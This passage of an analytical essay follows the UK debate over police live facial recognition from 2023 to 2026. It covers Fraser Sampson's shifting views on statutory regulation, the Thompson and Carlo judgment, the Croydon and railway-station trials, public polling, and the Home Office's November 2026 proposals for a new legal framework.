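Big Brother Watch's prediction of many wrongful flags proved incorrect that day, and Chiswick cited the result to MPs as proof of the technology's precision. The group also objected to scanning a crowd of people whom police did not suspect of anything, and that objection applies whatever the error rate.

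Chiswick also said that deterrence was a benefit, and that the Met had publicised the cameras widely for that reason. Byline Times asked whether the force had credible intelligence of an offence that LFR had deterred, and the Met replied with the statement about protest. Deterrence and the chilling effect both depend on people hearing about the cameras and staying away, so the Met cannot easily claim deterrence while dismissing the chilling effect. There is some survey evidence for the chilling effect. The London Policing Ethics Panel found in 2019 that younger people and people from Asian, Black and mixed ethnic groups were more likely to say they would avoid events with LFR.

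### Sampson's post of 17 May

Eleven days after the ceremony, Sampson published *The Commissioner discusses the new era for live facial recognition* (2023) on his office's blog. He called the Coronation the largest public deployment of AI-driven policing technology in British history, "possibly even in world history", and said he knew of none larger.

He may have been right, but the evidence is weak. Before the event, Pete Fussey, who advised Sampson's office on human rights, predicted that it would probably be the largest LFR operation ever seen in Europe (Moore, 2023, *Met Police announces intention to use live facial recognition at Coronation*). About 1.2 million people were expected on the streets, but most would never pass one of the three vans. Biometric Update mentions a report that police scanned 100,000 faces at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017, which would match or exceed the estimate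 above. The Coronation watchlist was large for its time, but the one the Met used in Ilford in January 2026 was over 60% longer.

Sampson's claim that the government's "de facto policy" was to put facial recognition at the heart of policing was better supported. A report by Fussey and William Webster, another academic, had just revealed that the policing minister, Chris Philp, was pushing for a national roll-out, according to Big Brother Watch's *Campaigners angered by Chris Philp's plans to expand facial recognition use* (2023). By Garbett's count, the Met deployed facial recognition six times in 2022, 23 times in 2023 and 231 times in 2025.

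Sampson wrote of a ban that the "ship sailed some time ago". This is a weak argument, since governments can withdraw a technology that is already in use. The European Parliament backed a ban on police LFR the following month, and the resulting EU law permits it only for narrow purposes such as finding abduction victims or preventing a specific terrorist threat. Sampson's better argument was that some victims and their families "will not forgive us" for rejecting a legitimate tool that might have changed what happened to them. He objected to banning the technology "in every case", and the European exceptions suggest that legislators much more hostile to it than he was came to agree.

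He then described oversight of this area as "incomplete, inconsistent and incoherent", and claimed almost everyone agreed that something better was urgently needed. There was less agreement than he suggested. A week later Chiswick told MPs that more oversight was not necessarily the answer, and argued for fewer bodies asking better questions. By the autumn 65 parliamentarians had called for an immediate stop to LFR.

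### Principles or a statute?

Sampson wrote in the post that he personally favoured "a principles-based approach over a rigid, statutory one". He wanted rules flexible enough to cover related technologies that were likely to follow. Some systems were already designed to infer people's gender, ethnicity, age or emotional state from camera footage. He thought that in a race with technology the law was "always hopelessly outrun".

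In a May 2023 post, Sampson said he preferred principles, although he had recognised a need for legislation in November 2022 and was calling for it again by 2026. The post also says that how to define and regulate facial recognition is a question for Parliament, and that police should follow "sensible rules that parliament has agreed on behalf of the citizen".

These statements are consistent if he had in mind something like the Surveillance Camera Code. Ministers write its principles, Parliament approves them, and ministers can revise them without a new Act. Parliament remains responsible without having to legislate for each new kind of camera.

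The Code had all these features, yet Sampson still found oversight incoherent. A principle such as proportionality doesn't determine who may go on a watchlist, which was the gap at issue in Bridges. If Parliament doesn't turn the principle into a rule, the police or ministers have to.

Sampson's sentence is also where he conflates "rigid" with "statutory". An Act could fix the permitted purposes, who authorises a deployment and what happens when police break the rules, then leave the technical details to a code. The licensing he had tentatively suggested the year before would probably have needed such an Act, at least if operating without a licence was to have legal consequences. His preference is a good reason to keep today's match thresholds out of primary legislation, but a much weaker reason to avoid primary legislation altogether.

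### The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill

While Sampson was defending principles, the government was planning to abolish the existing ones. Its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have repealed the duty to publish the Surveillance Camera Code and the requirement for a commissioner to oversee it. The bill would also have abolished the separate office of Biometrics Commissioner and transferred its functions to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner.

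Ministers presented this as simplification, since the ICO already regulated cameras under data protection law, and the roles did overlap. Chiswick listed the London mayor's policing office, the ICO, Sampson's office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission among the bodies the Met dealt with, and worried about "siloed oversight" by regulators who each saw part of the technology. She said she was no expert on the Bill but understood that the ICO would absorb the camera commissioner's role. The ICO would have kept its existing data protection powers, but the Bill did not make it responsible for the Code.

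Sampson replied that the Bill would scrap the only legal instrument directly addressing police LFR without "replacing it with anything". He had also written to tell the MPs examining the Bill that police accountability for facial recognition and voice analysis was among the most contentious issues in biometric surveillance, and that the Bill did not address it because it covered only fingerprints and DNA. In a later letter he warned of "a shortfall in oversight", according to Biometric Update's *UK Biometrics Commissioner says data protection law could leave gaps in oversight*.

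Sampson had the stronger argument. Removing the one document that deals with LFR by name leaves the remaining rules as fragmented as before, even if merging several regulators can make oversight simpler. Losing the Code would also have hurt the police, who would have had to rely more heavily on their own policies when someone challenged them in court.

The Bill ran out of time before the July 2024 general election and never became law. The next government's 2025 data protection law kept the Code and the commissioner's post, and the government appointed Webster as commissioner that year.

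### Resignation

Sampson had left well before then. The government had appointed him for only two years while it decided what to do with the two roles, and on 9 February 2023, less than three weeks before his term ended, the Home Secretary reappointed him. He agreed to stay until the Bill received royal assent, according to Computer Weekly's *Biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner resigns*, but the Bill was repeatedly delayed.

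Sampson gave notice on 1 August in his *Letter of resignation (accessible)* (2023). *Professor Sampson to resign as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner* (Jacques, 2023) reported that, for personal reasons, he would be abroad for "a substantial period" towards the end of the year and was "unable to find a practical way" to carry on. These stated reasons were practical and don't support describing the resignation as a protest. Some of the trade press, such as Biometric Update's *UK Biometrics Commissioner resigns in anticipation of role's elimination*, treated it mainly as a response to the abolition of his job. The Bill did matter, because its delays had stretched a temporary appointment well past its planned end.

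The government was still trying to abolish the Surveillance Camera Code when Suella Braverman, the Home Secretary, replied to Sampson on 5 September. In her three-sentence letter, *Response from the Home Secretary (accessible)* (2023), she thanked him for promoting compliance with the code.

### Facewatch

Sampson left office on 31 October 2023. The next day he became a non-executive director of Facewatch, a British company that sells live facial recognition to shops to combat shoplifting. Biometric Update's *Former UK biometrics commissioner joins Facewatch in advisory role* cites company registration records for these dates. Facewatch said the appointment showed its commitment to "the highest ethical and legal standards". Its chairman, Nick Fisher, said Sampson's expertise would be crucial to the company's expansion.

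Mark Johnson of Big Brother Watch told the Guardian that people in publicly paid oversight roles must not negotiate contracts "with the very companies they scrutinise while still in post". Sampson replied that he had taken specific measures to avoid any potential conflict of interest, "however limited that potential might be", and was satisfied that none had arisen.

The word "limited" is partly justified, since the Code did not bind shops and the ICO was Facewatch's main regulator. But Sampson also advised ministers on surveillance cameras, and during his last months in office Home Office officials had reportedly drawn up plans to lobby the ICO in favour of facial recognition in shops. His directorship began the day after he left office, so discussions about it almost certainly took place while he was still commissioner. That doesn't show that these discussions influenced anything he did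 in the role, and he had supported police use of the technology since 2021.

The appointment is still awkward for someone whose case rested so heavily on public trust. His predecessor Tony Porter had already gone to Corsight, so two successive camera commissioners had joined companies that sell facial recognition. Sampson has since written a regular column for Biometric Update, which names him as a Facewatch director on its page *Articles By Fraser Sampson*. Several columns are about policing, but others, such as *Why retail needs biometrics*, are on a subject in which he has a commercial interest.

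## New litigation and the move towards a statute (2024–2026)

As commissioner, Sampson had opposed the abolition of the Surveillance Camera Code. After the 2024 election prevented its abolition, he told the new government in *Facial recognition for policing* (August 2024) that the Code was "a good start" but did not go far enough. He was by then a director of Facewatch, which is relevant to his comparisons of the police with shops.

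In another column that month, *Remote biometric surveillance and policing*, he returned to his test of what is possible, permissible and acceptable. He thought police could reasonably infer public support from the way people give their facial images to phones and companies. This inference is weak because people choose to unlock a phone with their face but don't choose to have police scan them on a shopping street. Sampson seems to have partly recognised the problem, since he went on to ask how far the expectation was "borne out".

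He also wondered why a camera had met more resistance than the Taser, which gives people electric shocks. One answer is that officers aim a Taser at somebody they have a reason to confront but point the camera at everyone.

### Doubts about a new framework

In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a new legal framework for police facial recognition and similar technologies. Sampson wrote in *Why the latest consultation on UK police biometrics watchdog leaves too many questions* (February 2026) that the need for a new framework "remains far from clear".

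Most of his objections concerned the plan's scope. It covered police use but not shops, where he said companies were selling "plug-and-play" systems without any regulatory intervention. It also did not address people who might use the technology to unmask undercover officers. He also disliked an approach to data rights that, in his view, let wanted people "opt out" of being found.

He also asked why facial recognition needed its own regulator when the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 already covered scientific methods in criminal investigations. Police had successfully used technical testing and type approval, which certifies that equipment meets a standard, for road safety devices and DNA profiling. This suggestion fits poorly with his long-standing argument that showing the software works, as type approval can, doesn't settle who should be on a watchlist or whether to scan a crowd.

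### Thompson and Carlo

The next court case was about those matters. In February 2024 the Met's software matched Shaun Thompson with his brother, who was on the watchlist while on bail for a suspected attack on Thompson. Officers stopped, questioned and detained Thompson, and threatened to arrest him. He challenged the Met's policy together with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who had been avoiding protests and public events where police used LFR.

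The High Court ruled for the Met in April 2026. In an analysis on the media law blog Inforrm, William Page of Birmingham Law School was struck by how narrow the claim was. Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the interference with their rights to privacy, expression and assembly therefore had no proper basis in law. They did not argue that scanning crowds was unnecessary.

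The policy allowed LFR at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, and where police had specific intelligence about somebody's location. The claimants challenged only its use at crime hotspots. For these, the policy listed five categories of people who could go on a watchlist, each tied to types of offence or to court orders.

To find the hotspots, the Met divided London into hexagons and scored each one on three years of crime data. Hexagons in the top quarter for their local command area qualified. Officers could also rely on "operational experience", which the claimants thought too subjective. The judges took it to mean the force's specialist knowledge rather than an individual officer's whim.

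They distinguished Bridges because South Wales Police had an open-ended watchlist category and no limit on location, while the Met had written criteria for both. The criteria are clear, but they don't restrict the force very much. Because the Met ranks hexagons within each command area, about a quarter of every area will always qualify, however little crime it has. The Court of Appeal's example of a limit in 2020 was having grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be at the location, but a hotspot only shows where crimes happen.

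The judges left a lot undecided:

- They did not rule on whether the Met's use of LFR was necessary, or whether any particular deployment was proportionate.
- They did not examine discrimination closely, because the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" it. The policy says that officers "should consider" the likely effect on protected groups.
- They accepted that the Met may have used one watchlist at two locations, but treated this as a complaint about how officers applied the policy.
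- They declined to consider permanent cameras, calling the subject "speculation", although the Met had already tried them in Croydon.

By May 2026 Thompson had said that he intended to appeal.

### Sampson's case for an Act

Sampson used the judgment to argue for legislation in *Certainty vs flexibility* (May 2026), a column on whether Britain needs a Biometric Surveillance Act. He agreed with the Met's Commissioner, who had welcomed the ruling and warned of over-regulation, but thought under-regulation was risky too. He wrote that litigation was probably the most expensive way of making policy and "certainly the least predictable", and that seeing the police chief in front of a judge every few months did little for public confidence, even when the police won.

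An Act would change what people sued about, but it wouldn't stop them suing. In both Bridges and Thompson, judges had to decide whether a police force's own rules were clear enough. With a statute, they could more often ask whether the force had complied with it.

Sampson's other example was Hammersmith and Fulham, a west London council that had just announced cameras with LFR, object detection and alerts for aggression. The council planned to "auto-enrol" people onto its watchlists. Sampson asked what "auto-enrol" meant, whether the council would exchange facial images with the police, and whether it would use biometrics to enforce parking charges and council tax. He complained of a "postcode patchwork" in a city whose boroughs share a police service and a mayor, and added that people in Edinburgh or Belfast would find yet other approaches.

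This is the strongest part of the column, because a court ruling on the Met's policy doesn't settle what a council may do. The Surveillance Camera Code applies to councils, but Sampson considered it incomplete and incoherent.

He concluded that the rules "can't vary with the venue" and that law must sometimes be strict and certain. He credited Lord Sales, a former Supreme Court judge, with the point that strictness and certainty are the great strength of statute over case-by-case rulings.

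### A change of mind or a change of emphasis?

Three years earlier, Sampson had said he preferred principles to a rigid statute. One could read the 2026 column as a plain change of mind, because he now valued the strictness he had once objected to. If so, he moved quickly, because he had doubted the need for any new framework only three months before. The Thompson judgment and the Hammersmith scheme both came during those three months.

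Alternatively, he may have changed his emphasis. He had been asking Parliament to decide since 2022, and Computer Weekly's *UK police have 'culture of retention' around biometric data* reported another call for clear regulation in February 2023, three months before the post about principles. His doubts in February 2026 were largely about a framework he thought too narrow. In May he still worried about over-regulation, wanted strict law only "sometimes", and noted that police and councils already had discretion in areas such as health and safety and data protection. In both areas, Acts of Parliament set duties but leave organisations some choice about how to meet them.

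The second reading better fits his record on who should make the rules, but he does seem to have changed his mind about what kind of rules they should make. In 2023 he feared that the law would fail to keep up with technology, and by 2026 he was more worried that nobody could tell what the law was. He did not say which matters needed strict rules, although his examples suggest that watchlists are among them.

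### Croydon and the railway stations

Two London trials show that a low rate of false alerts is weak evidence that a deployment is worthwhile. The Met fixed cameras to lampposts in Croydon town centre and monitored them remotely, with officers in the street to make stops, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. British Transport Police, the railway force, used LFR 18 times at London stations.

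| | Croydon town centre | Railway stations |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2025 to March 2026 | February to July 2026 |
| Faces scanned | Almost 500,000 | Over 500,000 |
| False alerts | 1 | 1 |
| Arrests resulting from LFR | 173 | 0 |
| Reported change in crime | Down 10.5% on the previous year | Down during operations, by an unstated amount |

The Croydon arrest and crime figures come from the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The Guardian reported the station results on 29 September 2026, according to Slashdot's *500K Facial Recognition Scans at UK Stations Yield Zero Arrests* (2026). Carter (2026) noted in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* that the station trial cost £320,786 in equipment hire and staffing, or nearly £18,000 per deployment.

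Both systems wrongly flagged about one person in half a million. But the only alert at the stations was wrong, while in Croydon fewer than 1% of alerts were false.

British Transport Police gave some possible reasons for the lack of matches. In Jaffer (2026), *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, a spokesperson said the force had set "a deliberately high threshold to prioritise accuracy". If this meant the match threshold, the system may have missed people it should have caught. The watchlist was also limited to serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. Passengers could avoid the cameras too, since the force put up signs and offered other routes, according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*. Sampson had complained about this kind of opt-out. The opt-out can't be the whole explanation, because the Met also puts up signs,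 and it told the High Court that it made 801 arrests in a year from about four million faces. At that rate, the stations would have produced about 100 arrests.

Another possibility, which Sampson mentioned when he commented on the trial, is that hardly anyone on the watchlist walked past. He said police had to get many variables right, including the place, the time of day, the make-up of the watchlist and the likelihood that particular people would be there, according to *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), a summary of the Guardian report in the Russian newspaper Российская газета.

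He said that the technology must be "appropriate, proportionate and necessary", that the police had to show how each deployment met those criteria, and that their oversight boards should hold them "firmly to account". Carter also quotes him as saying that the technology works, but that shops and police need it for different things. A shop wants to keep offenders away, while police may be trying to catch them.

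The distinction is useful, but it makes the shop's success very hard to disprove, because having no matches could mean that the cameras deterred everyone or that they did nothing. British Transport Police could make the same claim. The force said that crime had fallen during its operations and that officers had made 13 arrests without a facial match. It credited the fall to wider police activity and the extra officers.

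This is also a reason to be cautious about Croydon. The 173 arrests are good evidence that the cameras found wanted people there, but the 10.5% fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they reduced crime, because Croydon also had extra officers on the street and crime might have fallen without either. The Home Office gives no figures for a similar area without cameras, and doesn't say whether some offenders went elsewhere. It also doesn't give the pilot's cost, so nobody can use these figures to compare value for money.

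In June 2026, when the cameras had scanned 330,000 faces, Big Brother Watch called the results "laughable" (*1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, 2026). British Transport Police extended the trial anyway (*BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*, 2026).

### What the public will accept

Most people in Britain support some police use of facial recognition, but it depends on the purpose. In a 2024 Alan Turing Institute study, 85% were comfortable with police checking identities at the border and about 60% with police looking for suspects in a crowd, according to Think Digital Partners' *Public wary of private companies using facial recognition data to tackle crime* (2024). Only 29% were comfortable with police using biometrics to judge whether someone was telling the truth.

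The study also found that 79% of people trusted police forces with these systems, compared with 38% who trusted retailers. This answers the question in the title of Sampson's later column, *Do we trust supermarkets more than the police with our biometrics?* (2026).

The polling company Opinium found in 2026 that 70% of Londoners supported some police use of facial recognition. More than half said police should use it only with a clear public benefit and strong safeguards, and 72% wanted the public to have a say. Two thirds worried that errors could lead to innocent people being arrested. Jaffer notes that a company selling facial verification commissioned the poll.

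These results support Sampson's case for limits, but they don't show that people want Parliament in particular to set them. The government's own research comes closer to showing that. Its consultation closed on 12 February 2026 with 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The Home Office reasonably did not treat these as representative of public opinion, since people who answer consultations tend to have strong views.

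It also used a nationally representative survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. The Home Office's *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* reports, apparently from the same survey, that two in three people supported police use and that their concerns included hacking, misuse and false identification. The government concluded from the consultation and its other engagement that the public supported specific legislation but differed on what it should contain.

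### The proposals of 4 November 2026

The government published its response in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). Under the previous government, ministers had called the existing rules comprehensive. The Home Office now described them as "a vast patchwork system" and promised a statutory framework through a Police Reform Bill. The main proposals are:

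- a law making clear that police use must be proportionate and led by intelligence;
- rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race;
- a statutory code of practice for police, and a separate code for businesses that use the technology against crime;
- an independent watchdog that would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies, monitor compliance and enforce standards.

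In extreme cases the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Sampson never had such a power as commissioner. The watchdog would still need to persuade a judge, so the final safeguard depends on litigation, which he thought a poor way to make policy. But a public body would bring the case, so somebody like Thompson would not have to.

The intelligence requirement looks less demanding. The Home Office says that police would use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area", which in London could mean nearly anywhere. British Transport Police found nobody in 18 deployments, but could probably have passed this test at every one. Requiring "reasonable grounds", the Court of Appeal's phrase in Bridges, would at least make an officer explain the belief.

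It is also unclear who police could look for besides wanted people. The same announcement praises the use of the technology at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, where police stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or registration rules. The software may have identified the other 79 correctly, but the new law will need to settle whether police should have been looking for them.

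As an example of a limit, policing minister Sarah Jones said she would not expect police to use the technology to find someone with an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws after criticism*. Most people would probably agree, but this limit would bind the police only if it became a rule about how serious an offence must be. The limit also matters for councils, because the framework would extend to other public bodies.

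### Webster's questions and the objections of civil-liberties groups

William Webster, the current commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November and then asked seven questions about them. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked:

1. which safeguards the Act would contain, and which the code;
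2. what the measures of necessity and proportionality would look like;
3. who would judge whether each use of the technology was effective and acceptable;
4. what meaningful oversight would involve in practice;
5. how national technical and operational standards would emerge;
6. how anyone would enforce compliance by businesses;
7. whether the watchdog would have enough resources.

The first and third are most relevant to Sampson's argument. If the Act only repeats that use must be necessary and proportionate, ministers or the watchdog will decide what is acceptable when they write the code. Parliament would then have approved a framework without settling who can go on a watchlist.

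Webster had also pointed out that the Bill would cover only England and Wales. *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech* (O'Sullivan, 2026) quotes his warning that Police Scotland could be left to decide for itself what was necessary and proportionate. The Bill might therefore end the differences between London boroughs that annoyed Sampson without ending the difference between London and Edinburgh.

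Civil-liberties groups had mostly asked for legislation too, but wanted it to do more. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform organisation, called for a law that would regulate tools based on what they do, whatever technology they use, and cover local councils and the tax and benefits authorities as well as the police. This is similar in breadth to Sampson's demand in February for rules that covered "the whole biometric ecosystem". The government has partly met both demands by including other public bodies and promising a code for businesses.

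Other objections are harder for a statute to meet. TechRadar reports that privacy groups call the cameras "an indiscriminate tool", and even with better watchlist rules the cameras would still scan everybody.

Big Brother Watch complained in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that facial recognition had spread through police forces and companies without specific legislation. The government has paid for three times as many LFR vans, and the Met plans fixed cameras in the West End. Ministers had not yet laid the Police Reform Bill before Parliament when Webster made his statement. Three days later, Big Brother Watch (2026) objected to another Met trial, in which 100 officers were using handheld devices to scan faces on the street.
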